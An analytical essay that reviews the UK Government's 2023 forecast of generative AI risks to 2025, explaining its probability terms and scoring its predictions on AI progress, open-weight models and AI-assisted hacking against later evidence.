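# The UK Government's 2023 Assessment of Generative AI Risks to 2025

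## What was the assessment, and how was it made?

The UK Government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* is a six-page forecast of the harm that generative AI might do to the public over roughly two years. Generative AI systems create new content, such as text, images, audio or video. The government released the assessment in late October 2023, a week before it hosted the first global summit on AI safety. The forecasts are based partly on intelligence assessments, and many use the probability language of UK intelligence analysts, in which a word such as "unlikely" stands for a stated range of percentages. The forecast period has ended, so most of the forecasts can now be checked.

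Wide public interest in the technology was less than a year old. OpenAI had released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, and it reached 100 million monthly users in two months, according to a chart in the assessment. TikTok took nine months and Spotify 55. Of the apps in the chart, only Threads was faster, at five days. The summit, held at the wartime code-breaking centre of Bletchley Park, was partly an attempt to catch up with the technology. One of its main aims was a shared understanding of the emerging risks, according to *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the UK Government's press release for the launch.

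The government published three papers together to prepare for the summit. The longest, "Capabilities and risks from frontier AI", was the summit's discussion paper. (Frontier AI is the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the best models of the day.) Annex A, "Future Risks of Frontier AI", came from the Government Office for Science and contained scenarios running to 2030. The assessment was Annex B. The government's web pages are dated 25 October, but the text of the press release gives Thursday 26 October, the day the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, gave a speech about the papers.

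The forecast was not revised with hindsight, although the web version of the assessment is labelled "Updated 28 April 2025". Its wording matches the original PDF. The update log on the publication page, *Frontier AI* (2023) from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), records only one change on that date, the addition of another scenarios report as Annex C.

### Authorship and sources

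The assessment names no authors and lists no references. A single sentence describes its evidence as existing and new research, intelligence assessments, expert views, and open sources (publicly available material).

Sunak (2023), in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, gave intelligence a larger role than the press release did. He told his audience at the Royal Society that the government had taken the "highly unusual step" of publishing its analysis, including "an assessment by the UK intelligence communities". This suggests that intelligence analysts made the judgements. The press release describes a report "drawing on sources including intelligence assessments", which would also fit a paper that officials elsewhere in government wrote using intelligence as one source. Neither text names a specific body as responsible for the assessment. The Independent's *Watch live* (2023) credited the analysis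 to the Government Office for Science, but the press release credits that office only with Annex A.

An obvious candidate is the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments for the prime minister from secret and open material and covers emerging technology. It does not list this assessment among its work, though, and the evidence that it wrote it is circumstantial. The style does support Sunak's version. The drafters use the intelligence profession's probability terms throughout, and at one point write "We assess that", the stock phrase of an intelligence paper. Other published assessments are clearer about who wrote them. When the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence agency, issued *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* in January 2024, it named its own assessment team as the author and explained what that team does.

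The missing references matter more than the missing names, because without references a reader cannot tell which judgements rest on secret reporting and which on a published paper or an expert's hunch. A referenced version may exist that the public has not seen. Six months before the assessment was published, the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post and team within the Joint Intelligence Organisation that sets standards for intelligence assessment, told analysts to keep a fully referenced copy of each product for audit in its *Professional Development Framework for all-source intelligence assessment* (2023). It is also unclear whether outside experts reviewed the assessment. DSIT lists a panel of eight experts who reviewed the discussion paper, including Yoshua Bengio, Arvind Narayanan and Paul Christiano, but does not mention whether they also saw the annexes.

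### Scope and definitions

The assessment defines safety and security as the "protection, wellbeing and autonomy of civil society and the population", and it excludes military uses of generative AI, such as battlefield targeting. It defines a risk as any situation that exposes people to harm, while a threat requires somebody who intends the harm, such as a fraudster using a cloned voice. Accidents therefore count as risks, so a hospital relying on a model's invented answer would be within scope.

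The drafters also explain why they limited the paper to what they considered the key risks and to a short horizon, 2025. The implications of generative AI were hard to judge because progress was fast, researchers had no agreed way to measure and compare models, and the models could do so many things.

The assessment defines frontier models as those that match or exceed "today's most advanced models", meaning those of October 2023. Read literally, this includes every later model as good as the best of that autumn, even many that nobody would have called advanced by 2025. For forecasts about the frontier, it makes more sense to compare models with the best of their own time.

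### The probability yardstick

Intelligence agencies have long had trouble with words like "probable", which a writer and a reader can understand quite differently. Pressure to fix this grew in the UK after the Iraq war. Lord Butler's official review of 2004 found that several key pre-war judgements had not properly reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024, *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*). The government set up PHIA in response. Defence Intelligence, the Ministry of Defence's intelligence arm, had developed the first version of the probability yardstick slightly earlier, in the early 2000s, and analysts across government now use an updated version (Defence Intelligence, 2023). The assessment prints the yardstick after its conclusions, so a reader who starts at the beginning meets the terms well before they are explained.

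| Term | Probability | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% | 2.5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | 15% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | 30% |
| Realistic possibility | 40–50% | 45% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | 65% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% | 85% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% | 97.5% |

The midpoints are useful for scoring but are not part of the official scale. The gaps between the bands are deliberate because, as Defence Intelligence explains, a continuous scale would give a false impression of accuracy. An analyst who puts an event at 37% has no term for it and must round to "unlikely" or "realistic possibility". PHIA's own version goes a little further to avoid that impression, marking most of its boundaries as approximate and stopping its outer bands short of 0% and 100%.

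Assessments use the yardstick's terms instead of a figure such as "30%" because, according to PHIA's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), most intelligence judgements do not come from quantitative data, and a bare number would look more precise than the reasoning behind it. PHIA also says that the yardstick disciplines writers by making them settle on a band, and that its terms match an average reader's understanding as closely as possible.

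Experiments only partly support that last claim. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, tested 1,202 adults in Canada and the United States with NATO's similar scale, on which "unlikely" means 10–40% and "likely" means 60–90%. Participants first saw the scale and then read an invented intelligence forecast about the survival of 1,000 displaced civilians. The forecast gave the probability as a word, a range of numbers or both, and participants estimated the probability the analyst had in mind. Among people who had seen the full scale, about 40% of those given only the word chose a figure inside the intended range, compared with about 69% of those given numbers, with or without the word. In the word-only group, the median estimates for "likely" and "unlikely" were both close to 50%, because so many people chose 50%. The participants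 were members of the public, and ministers' advisers might do better, but the UK bands are mostly narrower than NATO's and so easier to miss.

A more recent and much larger survey covered the UK terms directly. In an online quiz run by the mathematician Adam Kucharski, more than 5,000 people put a percentage on each of 19 phrases, without a yardstick or surrounding text. Kucharski, in *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, found that people disagreed most about "realistic possibility". Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, calculated a median of 60% for that phrase, with the middle four-fifths of answers running from 25% to 80%. Officially it means 40–50%. The median was 20% for "unlikely" and 5% for "highly unlikely", both below their official bands. The medians for the other four terms fell within their bands, but right at the edge. Readers who skip the key will tend to take the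 low terms to mean lower probabilities than the analysts intended, and will probably read "realistic possibility" as better than even. Misreading that phrase matters little here, since the assessment uses it for only one judgement.

### How to score the forecasts

Fixed probability bands may have faults as a way to communicate, but they make it possible to score a forecast afterwards, provided the forecast is definite enough. Under PHIA's standards, judgements should contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. A judgement is scorable if it has all three and its outcome is clear enough to check.

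The usual measure is the Brier score. As set out in *How to measure metacognition*, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability f and the outcome c, where c is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

(f − c)²

Lower scores are better, and the score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. For example, the assessment rated generative AI as unlikely to fully automate computer hacking by 2025. "Unlikely" covers 25–35%, with a midpoint of 30%, or 0.30. The score is (0.30 − 0)² = 0.09 if full automation did not happen and (0.30 − 1)² = 0.49 if it did.

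Mandel and Irwin point out that the midpoint of a range is its expected value under any symmetric assumption about where in the range the analyst's real opinion lies. Choosing another value makes little difference. Using 25% or 35% instead of 30% gives a score between 0.06 and 0.12 if hacking was not fully automated, and between 0.42 and 0.56 if it was.

A forecaster who uses a stronger term risks a worse score. "Almost certain", taken as 97.5%, scores less than 0.001 when the event happens and 0.95 when it does not. "Realistic possibility" scores 0.20 or 0.30, so a forecaster who uses it cannot do very well or very badly. The natural baseline is 0.25, the score for answering 50% to every question. Experts do not always beat it. *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials* reports that trial leaders put the chance of finishing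 on time at 72% on average, but only 13% of the trials did. Their average score on that question was 0.52.

Two cautions apply when scoring a paper this short. First, events given a 30% chance should happen about three times in ten, so a single surprise does not show that a forecaster was wrong to say "unlikely". Second, a forecaster can get a good average by answering easy questions. One component of the Brier score depends only on how varied the outcomes were. When nearly everything on the list happens, that component is close to zero, and a forecaster who kept writing "almost certain" gets an excellent score. The assessment contains many judgements of that kind, so its average has to be read together with how hard the questions were.

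### A horizon that moves

The assessment sets no exact end date for its forecasts. The "to 2025" in its title could mean up to the start of that year or through to its end. Individual judgements use "by 2025" or "to 2025", but one uses "over the next 18 months", which runs to late April 2025 if counted from publication. Another, on the spread of synthetic media (AI-made text, images, audio and video), uses "by 2026".

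The time frame is inconsistent even within a single forecast. In the summary, generative AI is more likely to amplify existing risks than to create new ones "by 2025", but nearly the same sentence in the body opens with "Over the next 18 months". This is a guess, but the drafters may have counted 18 months from an early draft in mid-2023, which would end around the start of 2025. Journalists gave a longer period, with The Independent reporting that the risks would arrive "within two years". Government usage was no more consistent. In January 2024 the NCSC wrote "over the next two years", "to 2025" and "over the next eighteen months" in the same short document.

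The period could therefore reasonably be read as ending as early as 31 December 2024 or as late as 31 December 2025. A full year of new models separates those dates, which could make a correct forecast about AI capabilities wrong. The end of 2025 seems the better default, since most people would understand "to 2025" that way, but a verdict that holds at both dates is stronger than one that depends on the choice.

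### "Can" and "could"

More seriously, much of the paper is not forecast in the sense that PHIA requires. The longest passage lists six kinds of risk, from cyber-attacks to instructions for making weapons, as the most significant that "could manifest by 2025". Only the entry on cyber-attacks uses a term from the yardstick, in its judgement about automated hacking. In the others, generative AI "can be used" to spread disinformation or to assemble knowledge about physical attacks, or "could lead to" a polluted supply of public information. Earlier, the paper similarly states that generative AI "has the potential" to enhance terrorists' abilities.

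No event could prove such statements wrong. If terrorists made no use of AI for a decade, it would still be true that they could have. Readers also disagree about what probability "could happen" implies. In Kucharski's data, as Thimons tabulates them, the median answer is 40%, and the middle four-fifths of answers run from 15% to 60%.

PHIA's guidance of March 2025 warns against this habit, with the example "if X were to occur then Y might happen", because such phrases imply a judgement without making clear what it is. PHIA's framework of April 2023, which predates the assessment, gives the same warning with almost the same example.

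The wording is partly defensible, because a list of risks serves a different purpose from a list of predictions. A government may reasonably want to warn of an attack with a 3% chance if the attack would be terrible, and "can be used" often plainly describes what existing tools already did in 2023. But the yardstick has a term for a 3% chance, "remote chance", and the assessment did not use it for any of its judgements, so a minister reading the six entries could not tell the remote dangers from the probable ones.

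Some sentences fail for other reasons. Several use "will" without qualification, such as the forecast that AI will sharply increase "the speed and scale of some threats", which leaves the outcome undefined. Others rank two possibilities, such as amplified risks and new ones, without giving the probability of either.

### No confidence ratings

UK analysts are supposed to convey both how probable an event is and how well supported that estimate is. PHIA has them rate their confidence as high, moderate or low after considering the quality of the information, the rigour of the analysis, and how complex and volatile the subject is. Analysts might judge two events "unlikely", one based on years of good data and the other on very little evidence. A new report is more likely to change the second estimate.

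The assessment gives no confidence ratings, though they were already part of the profession's practice in 2023. The April framework called for a "robust Analytical Confidence Method" and for even the most junior analysts to attach a confidence assessment to their probabilities. Hughes and colleagues, whose research for the Joint Intelligence Organisation and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ ran from June 2023 to January 2024, describe analysts as trained in both the yardstick and the confidence ratings. Public versions may have followed a looser custom, since the NCSC's January 2024 assessment also included the yardstick but not the ratings.

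Without confidence ratings, though, the forecast about automated hacking looks as firm as the forecast that larger language models would be released. The assessment stated that AI progress had "greatly outpaced expert expectations" since 2020 and that unforeseen risks would almost certainly appear. Under PHIA's criteria, at least some of its judgements would presumably have earned a low or moderate rating, especially those about how quickly the technology would improve.

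## What did it predict, and how did people respond?

The UK Government expected generative AI to worsen existing dangers, such as fraud, hacking, propaganda and terrorism, more than to create new ones. It predicted that the technology would sharply increase the speed and scale of some threats and let less skilled people attempt attacks that had been beyond them.

The assessment predicted that progress was unlikely to slow and that developers would almost certainly release larger and more capable language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. It described as "unclear" how far these gains would carry over into practical applications by 2025. Its summary made a firmer prediction, that productivity and innovation would accelerate across healthcare, finance and information technology.

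The assessment predicted that companies would keep their lead in the most advanced work because they had the researchers, money, computing power and data. It includes a chart showing that industry teams built 20 of the 21 notable AI systems of 2022 and academic teams built none, whereas academics had built 11 of 14 in 2010. It also predicted that open-weight models, which anyone can download and which it calls "open source", would improve but were highly unlikely to overtake the best commercial models. It raised concerns about open-weight models because they were spreading quickly and some had no effective safeguards against misuse.

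The assessment judged it highly likely that criminals would adopt generative AI as quickly as everyone else, with a few innovators ahead of the rest. It expected this to make scams, ransomware, voice cloning and child sexual abuse images more frequent and more sophisticated. Generative AI might also help terrorists with propaganda, recruitment and attack planning. But anyone planning a sophisticated physical attack would still have to obtain materials, and the assessment said this would almost certainly remain an obstacle.

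The UK Government sorted the risks into three overlapping domains. It expected digital risks, such as cybercrime and hacking, to be the most likely and have the highest impact up to 2025, although AI would also improve digital defences. It expected risks to political systems and societies, such as the manipulation of whole populations, to grow until they were "as significant as digital risks". Physical risks would likely rise as generative AI entered critical infrastructure and buildings. The ranking is a little unclear because the phrase "to 2025" is used both for the dominance of digital risks and for the growth of political risks to match them. The government probably meant that political risks would start lower and draw level towards the end of the period.

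The assessment considered amplified risks "more likely" than new ones, yet it also judged that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge. If an unanticipated threat counts as a new risk, then new risks were at least 95% probable, and amplified risks could be only slightly more probable. Presumably the comparison meant that most of the harm would come from existing risks.

### The six types of risk

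The six risks that the drafters considered most significant do not correspond exactly to the three domains. The first is cyber-attacks. Generative AI could help attackers replicate malware or tailor phishing messages, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. The drafters thought experiments in using it to find software vulnerabilities and evade detection were much less mature.

"Increased digital vulnerabilities" are weaknesses in the AI systems themselves. An attacker might corrupt the data a model learns from (data poisoning), feed it text that hijacks its output (prompt injection), extract sensitive training data (model inversion) or alter an input so that the model misclassifies it (perturbation). An organisation that builds a model into an important system takes on these weaknesses.

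Under "erosion of trust in information", the assessment described realistic bots and deepfakes polluting public debate, which could affect financial markets, criminal justice and trust in government. By 2026, synthetic media "could comprise a large proportion of online content". Watermarks, which label content as AI-made, were not yet reliable.

The fourth type, political and societal influence, covers deliberate persuasion. The drafters wrote that AI tools had already persuaded people on political issues, but gave no source. In the longer discussion paper, DSIT describes the kind of experiment they may have had in mind. About 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and in a later survey they agreed with that side considerably more often.

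"Insecure use and misuse" can happen without an attacker. A hospital or bank might leak data, discriminate against people or act on a model's invented answer, and a mistake in a large organisation could cause failures elsewhere. Another concern was that critical services could come to depend on a few suppliers whose workings outsiders cannot see.

The last type is weapon instruction, meaning the use of generative AI to gather knowledge about physical attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. Attackers would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge, the practical skill that written instructions do not convey. The drafters thought that these barriers were already falling and that AI could make them fall faster. DSIT was more cautious in the discussion paper, which included two caveats missing from the assessment: that experts disagreed about the size of the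 biological risk, and that researchers had not yet tested whether AI helped more than an ordinary web search.

The six do not include fraud or child sexual abuse images, although the summary names both among the digital risks most likely to occur. The assessment also does not cover humans losing control of AI, which has its own section in the discussion paper.

The conclusions add the opposite risk that, if people misunderstood the technology, "disproportionate public anxiety" could stop them adopting it and put some benefits out of reach. DSIT went further and called a loss of trust in AI the "overarching risk".

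### The main forecasts

The table lists the most definite forecasts in the assessment. It includes a date where the assessment gives one, and the other forecasts presumably run to 2025, as in the title. Wording in quotation marks is not from the probability yardstick, so it has no numerical band.

| Forecast | Term used | Band |
|---|---|---|
| The pace of AI development will slow (to 2025) | Unlikely | 25–35% |
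| Developers will release larger, higher-performing language models | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Open-source models will be more capable than leading commercial ones (by 2025) | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Generative AI will fully automate computer hacking (by 2025) | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Criminals will succeed in using generative AI to create novel malware (to 2025) | "Less likely" | None |
| Generative AI will keep lowering barriers for less sophisticated attackers | Almost certain | 95–100% |
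| Criminals will adopt generative AI at the same rate as the general population | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Criminal use will accelerate the frequency and sophistication of scams, fraud, child sexual abuse images and other crimes | Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Physical supply chains will remain an obstacle to using generative AI for sophisticated physical attacks | Almost certain | 95–100% |
| Physical risks will rise as generative AI enters more physical systems | Likely | 55–75% |
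| Generative AI will speed up some related technologies, such as quantum computing and biotechnology (to 2025) | Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Generative AI will amplify existing risks more than create new ones (by 2025) | "More likely" | None |
| Political and societal risks will become as significant as digital risks (to 2025) | "Will" | None |
| Synthetic media will make up a large proportion of online content (by 2026) | "Could" | None |

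The drafters gave the forecasts about automated hacking and a slowdown in AI progress roughly a 30% chance each, which makes them bolder than they sound.

The malware forecast is much vaguer. "Less likely" seems to compare novel malware with the scams and other crimes rated 80–90% likely, so it would fit a probability of 70% as well as one of 5%.

### Press coverage

Few journalists treated the assessment separately from the other papers. One exception was the BBC's *AI could worsen cyber-threats, report warns*, which opened with cyber-attacks and the loss of trust in online content, then turned to terrorists planning biological or chemical attacks. *Report warns AI could worsen cyber threat*, in the trade publication CIR Magazine, also began with cyber-attacks and terrorism. Both articles gave terrorism more prominence than the assessment did, since it ranked digital risks first. The BBC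 reported that the obstacles to biological and chemical attacks were falling, but left out the judgement that physical supply chains would almost certainly remain an impediment.

The BBC also reported that AI was "likely" to help create faster, more effective and larger cyber-attacks by 2025. In the passage it quoted, the government wrote only that generative AI "can be used" for this, and gave no probability. CIR Magazine made the same change in nearly the same words, so it may have followed the BBC, or both may have worked from the same briefing. The error probably did little harm, because the government concluded, more confidently than the BBC, that AI would almost certainly multiply risks by increasing "the speed, scale and sophistication of attacks".

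The BBC asked two outside experts for comment. Joseph Jarnecki, who studied cyber threats at the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank, said language models would help hackers imitate the tone of official letters, which criminals had found hard to do. Rachel Coldicutt, an expert on the social impact of technology, thought the summit put too much weight on future risks, and that this suited technology companies, which had more to lose from regulation of their current products. But she thought the government's papers were moderating some of the fervour about futuristic threats, and that they showed a gap between "the political position and the actual technical one".

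### Expert reactions

The Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to PM speech on AI* contains comments from more than twenty specialists on Sunak's speech and the accompanying papers. None mentioned the assessment by name, and most were responding to the speech or the discussion paper, so their comments are poor evidence of what experts thought of the assessment's forecasts.

Researchers were divided over the papers and the speech. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved that near-term social risks got more attention than early signs had suggested, but called the neglect of AI's environmental impact "a huge oversight". Nicole Wheeler, a microbiology researcher at the University of Birmingham, thought the risks in the discussion paper were not over-hyped and that many had already appeared. Wheeler thought specialised biology models posed a greater risk of biological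 attacks than frontier models did for the time being.

Mike Cook of King's College London took nearly the opposite view of the speech, calling its talk of terrorism, chemical weapons and extinction "emotive claims" that distracted people from harms already happening. Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath agreed that fake news and fraud deserved attention, but objected to the focus on existential threats. Tayyar Madabushi's own research suggested that models were unlikely to develop reasoning abilities just by being larger, a much stronger claim than the doubts expressed in the assessment about how useful the next models would be.

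Computer Weekly's *Sunak sets scene for upcoming AI Safety Summit* reports the same complaint about priorities. Ben Brooks, head of policy at the AI company Stability AI, argued that focusing on frontier risks meant concentrating on "a small basket of speculative risks" and ignoring everyday ones. Yet the assessment covered much of what these critics wanted. It covered roughly the next two years, left out loss of control and emphasised fraud, abuse images and disinformation. Perhaps they overlooked it because it was an annex to a much longer paper.

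### Influence and later use

The clearest early use of the assessment is in the discussion paper, where DSIT wrote that frontier AI would almost certainly continue to lower the barriers for less sophisticated threat actors. DSIT cited only the assessment in support, but the assessment's judgement was about generative AI, which includes image generators and voice-cloning tools. The discussion paper expressly excludes the image generator DALL·E 3 from frontier AI. A cheap voice-cloning tool could therefore help confirm the original forecast without being relevant to DSIT's version.

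The two papers share other wording, and DSIT's footnotes partly make up for the references missing from the assessment. DSIT repeated the passage on faster and larger cyber intrusions without a citation, but it cited a 2023 article by West, "How AI will transform the 2024 elections", for an almost identical sentence about "hyper-targeted content with unprecedented scale and sophistication". If the assessment's version came from the same article, at least that claim was based on public commentary and not on secret intelligence.

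The summit's session on misuse reached a similar but milder conclusion. According to the chairs' summaries in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), systems such as GPT-4 made it "slightly easier" for less sophisticated people to carry out attacks. The summaries do not cite the assessment, and the idea was common by then, so the similarity is weak evidence that the assessment influenced the session.

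A month later, researchers at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, came to much the same view of the risks. In *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023) drew on interviews and focus groups with about 50 people from government, universities, industry and civil society. They found that generative AI mostly increased the speed and scale of existing dangers, and hoped this finding would dampen "unwarranted hysteria". They used the same three domains (digital, physical and political), taken from a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI led by Miles Brundage.

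The agreement is useful support because the interviews ran from June to September 2023, so the participants could not have been repeating a paper published in October. But it is not fully independent, because some participants came from government, and officials already knew this group's work, since DSIT's discussion paper cites an earlier report led by Janjeva.

Disinformation was the risk that came up most often in the Turing interviews, while the assessment put digital risks first. Janjeva and colleagues also gave fraud and child sexual abuse material their own entries. They pointed out that investigators might miss real abuse images among the fakes, or spend scarce time on images of children who had not been physically abused. They also argued that unreliable models could still favour attackers, because a criminal loses little when a model writes bad malware, but a similar error by a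 defender can lead to a serious breach. They were more reassuring than the assessment about weapons, stressing the large technical leap from questioning a chatbot to making a lethal substance.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's report *Large language models and generative AI* (2024) also cites the assessment several times. One footnote repeats the forecast that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking by 2025, to qualify a passage about AI tools that might improve and copy themselves. The footnote omits the forecast's numerical range of 25–35%, so peers reading it would probably have assumed a lower chance. Another footnote cites the assessment for the idea that an advanced model without enough safeguards could cause a catastrophe. The assessment offers little support for this. It discusses cascading failures and poor security controls, but no catastrophe on the scale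 the committee had in mind, with more than 1,000 deaths or over £10 billion in damage.

The committee shared the assessment's main conclusion, finding that the most immediate security concerns came from AI making existing malicious activities easier, not from "qualitatively new risks". But it complained that the government had no publicly agreed framework for assessing AI risks, which made their size and priority hard to judge, and it asked for a public risk register. The assessment had evidently not met that need, since it was six pages long and gave no probability for most of its main risks.

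Neither the government nor outside researchers appear to have published a review of the assessment's accuracy. The scenarios in its companion paper, Annex A, have had more attention. Officials across government used them to test policies, and GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* replaced them with an updated set in 2026.

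## Were its forecasts about AI progress and hacking right?

The forecasts about AI progress held up well. They matter most because every predicted threat assumed that the models would keep improving. The main cyber forecast, that AI was unlikely to fully automate hacking, also held up well, although events in September 2025 came close enough to full automation that the exact wording matters.

### The pace of progress

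The UK Government thought AI progress was unlikely to slow, meaning a 25–35% chance, and progress in fact sped up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, combines many benchmark tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The top score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. The 90% range for the speed-up is wide, from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier rate, but even the low end is an acceleration.

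METR (2026), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, estimates how long a task can be, in human working time, before a model's chance of completing it falls to half. That length was about three and a half minutes for the March 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4 and more than five hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. The second figure is rough, with a range from under three hours to over twelve, partly because METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. The trend is clearer, with task length doubling about every 196 days since 2019, but every 131 days among models released since 2023 and every 89 days among those released since 2024.

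The forecast was right whether its horizon is the end of 2024 or the end of 2025, and its Brier score is 0.09. After six months, though, a reader could reasonably have judged it wrong. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early April 2024, the top score in Epoch AI's table rose by less than two points, from 125.8 to 127.3, which is well within the margin of error. By December 2024 it was 142.

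The assessment also rated it almost certain that developers would release "larger" and better language models. Most companies do not publish the size of their models, but the computation used in training is a fair substitute. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's Llama 3.1-405B (July 2024) took nearly twice as much as GPT-4, and xAI's Grok 3 (February 2025) about 17 times as much. This forecast was right too, but size was only one reason models improved. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, a change the assessment did not anticipate. Since then the top score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without this feature, according to Epoch AI.

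The 2023 assessment called it "unclear" how far better models would lead to better practical applications, so it made no forecast on this point that can be checked. Models did become much better at programming. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on two years of government tests of more than 30 advanced systems, found that in late 2023 the best models completed less than 5% of software tasks that would take a human at least an hour. By mid-2025 they completed over 40%. Some of the gain came from scaffolds, the software that developers build around a model so that it can use tools and split up its work. In late 2024 the best scaffolds raised success on one programming benchmark by almost 40%.

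The assessment's doubts were reasonable in other areas. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a wide review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, AI agents still could not plan and book travel because they failed too often on long tasks, and no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses such as medicine.

### Companies, open-weight models and governments

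The forecast that private companies would continue to lead in AI was safe and correct. Companies built every model near the top of Epoch AI's table at the end of 2025. The best model from any other kind of organisation was Falcon-180B, built by a research institute in the United Arab Emirates. It scored 111, compared with 154 for the leading model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

The reasons behind the forecast were less accurate, especially the one about computing power. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a hundredth of the computation that xAI used for Grok 3, and the March 2025 version of V3 scored within two points of Grok 3 on Epoch AI's index. The forecast still holds because DeepSeek is a private company, but a huge supply of computing power was evidently less essential than the drafters thought.

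The assessment gave open-weight models only a 10–20% chance of overtaking the leading commercial ones. They came closest in the summer of 2024, when Llama 3.1-405B tied with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in Epoch AI's ratings for about seven weeks, until OpenAI released o1-mini. The gap soon reopened, and the best open-weight model was about eight points behind at the end of 2024 and about nine behind at the end of 2025. The forecast was therefore right at both dates, with a Brier score of about 0.02.

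The forecast would be wrong only if open-weight models were compared with GPT-4, the best model of October 2023. An open-weight model from DeepSeek matched GPT-4 in May 2024, and later ones surpassed it.

How far the open-weight models lagged depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of three and a half months up to October 2025, and the UK AI Security Institute estimated four to eight months. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. One likely explanation, which the institute also suggests for its own range, is that trailing developers tune their models more heavily for well-known benchmarks. If so, the longer estimates are closer to the truth and support the forecast even more strongly.

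The assessment also concluded that governments were highly likely (80–90%) to lack full insight into companies' progress. This came true, but almost any gap in a government's knowledge would have made it true. The UK learned far more than it had known in 2023. The UK AI Security Institute began testing models in November 2023, sometimes before their public release. Still, its researchers often lacked the access needed to retrain a model for a particular purpose, and they warn that they may have underestimated what models can do. In a study of political persuasion, they had to use Epoch AI's estimates of how much computation had gone into some commercial models because the true figures were unknown.

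### How the official view of hacking changed

Three months after the assessment came out, the NCSC published its own forecast for the next two years. Its most useful part was a table of uplift, the extra ability that AI would give to different kinds of attacker. The ratings, from lowest to highest, are minimal, moderate, plain "uplift" and significant.

| Stage of attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, companies selling to states, organised crime | Less skilled hackers for hire, criminals and activists |
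|---|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Moderate | Moderate | Uplift |
| Phishing, social engineering and passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant (from a low base) |
| Malware and other tools | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal | Moderate (from a low base) |
| Lateral movement (spreading through a network) | Minimal | Minimal | None |
| Exfiltration (removing data) | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

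The NCSC's document gave detail to the assessment's claim that AI would lower the barriers for less sophisticated attackers, but it is not quite consistent. Its table lists a moderate gain for novices in making malware and other tools, whereas according to the text, any such gain was highly likely to go only to attackers who were already capable. The NCSC also judged that more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025.

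By May 2025 the NCSC was more worried. In *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, it judged that attackers were almost certainly already using AI to research vulnerabilities and write basic malware. It expected the most significant development to come from finding and exploiting software flaws, where the 2023 assessment had described experiments as "significantly less mature". It still thought fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely up to 2027, and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The 2023 assessment had given the same probability for an earlier date, but had not limited its forecast to advanced attacks.

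### Phishing, malware and software flaws

Attackers used generative AI for phishing, as the assessment had said they could. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI very likely contributed to the rise in phishing and deepfakes between 2024 and 2025. It appeared to play a limited role in the theft of data and passwords, secondary to other causes. Nobody knows how many attacks AI added overall, because better detection would also raise the number recorded.

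Evidence from criminal markets supports the same conclusion. The Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) found that sellers on underground forums advertised nearly every notable AI tool as helping with phishing. A follow-up, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), reported productivity gains for attackers in reconnaissance, social engineering and malware development in the last quarter of 2025.

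The forecast that criminals would be "less likely" to create novel malware with AI is harder to judge. In November 2025 the Google Threat Intelligence Group listed five malware families with new AI features, three of which it had seen in real operations. The best documented is PROMPTSTEAL, which Google identified in June 2025 and called the first malware it had seen query a language model during a live operation. But APT28, which used it against Ukraine, is backed by the Russian government, and the forecast was about criminals.

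The other cases are weaker or less clear. PROMPTFLUX had file names that suggested a criminal author, but it was unfinished and could not break into a victim's device. The ransomware PROMPTLOCK was a proof of concept. QUIETVAULT is the best candidate for a criminal success, because it stole login credentials in real operations and used AI tools already on the victim's machine to look for more, but Google does not say who was behind it.

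All of these programs consult a model while they run. Those that rely on an outside AI service are fragile, because the provider can close the account. Criminals can also have a model write ordinary malware in advance, and underground markets were selling AI-generated ransomware by the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. But AI had mostly made existing kinds of attack faster or larger.

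The malware forecast was probably right at the end of 2024, when, according to Google, attackers mainly used AI for technical support. Whether it was still right a year later depends on what "novel" means. AI-written ransomware would not count if it works like other ransomware, but a program that queries an AI model as it runs probably would. The forecast cannot be scored because it neither defines "novel" nor gives a probability.

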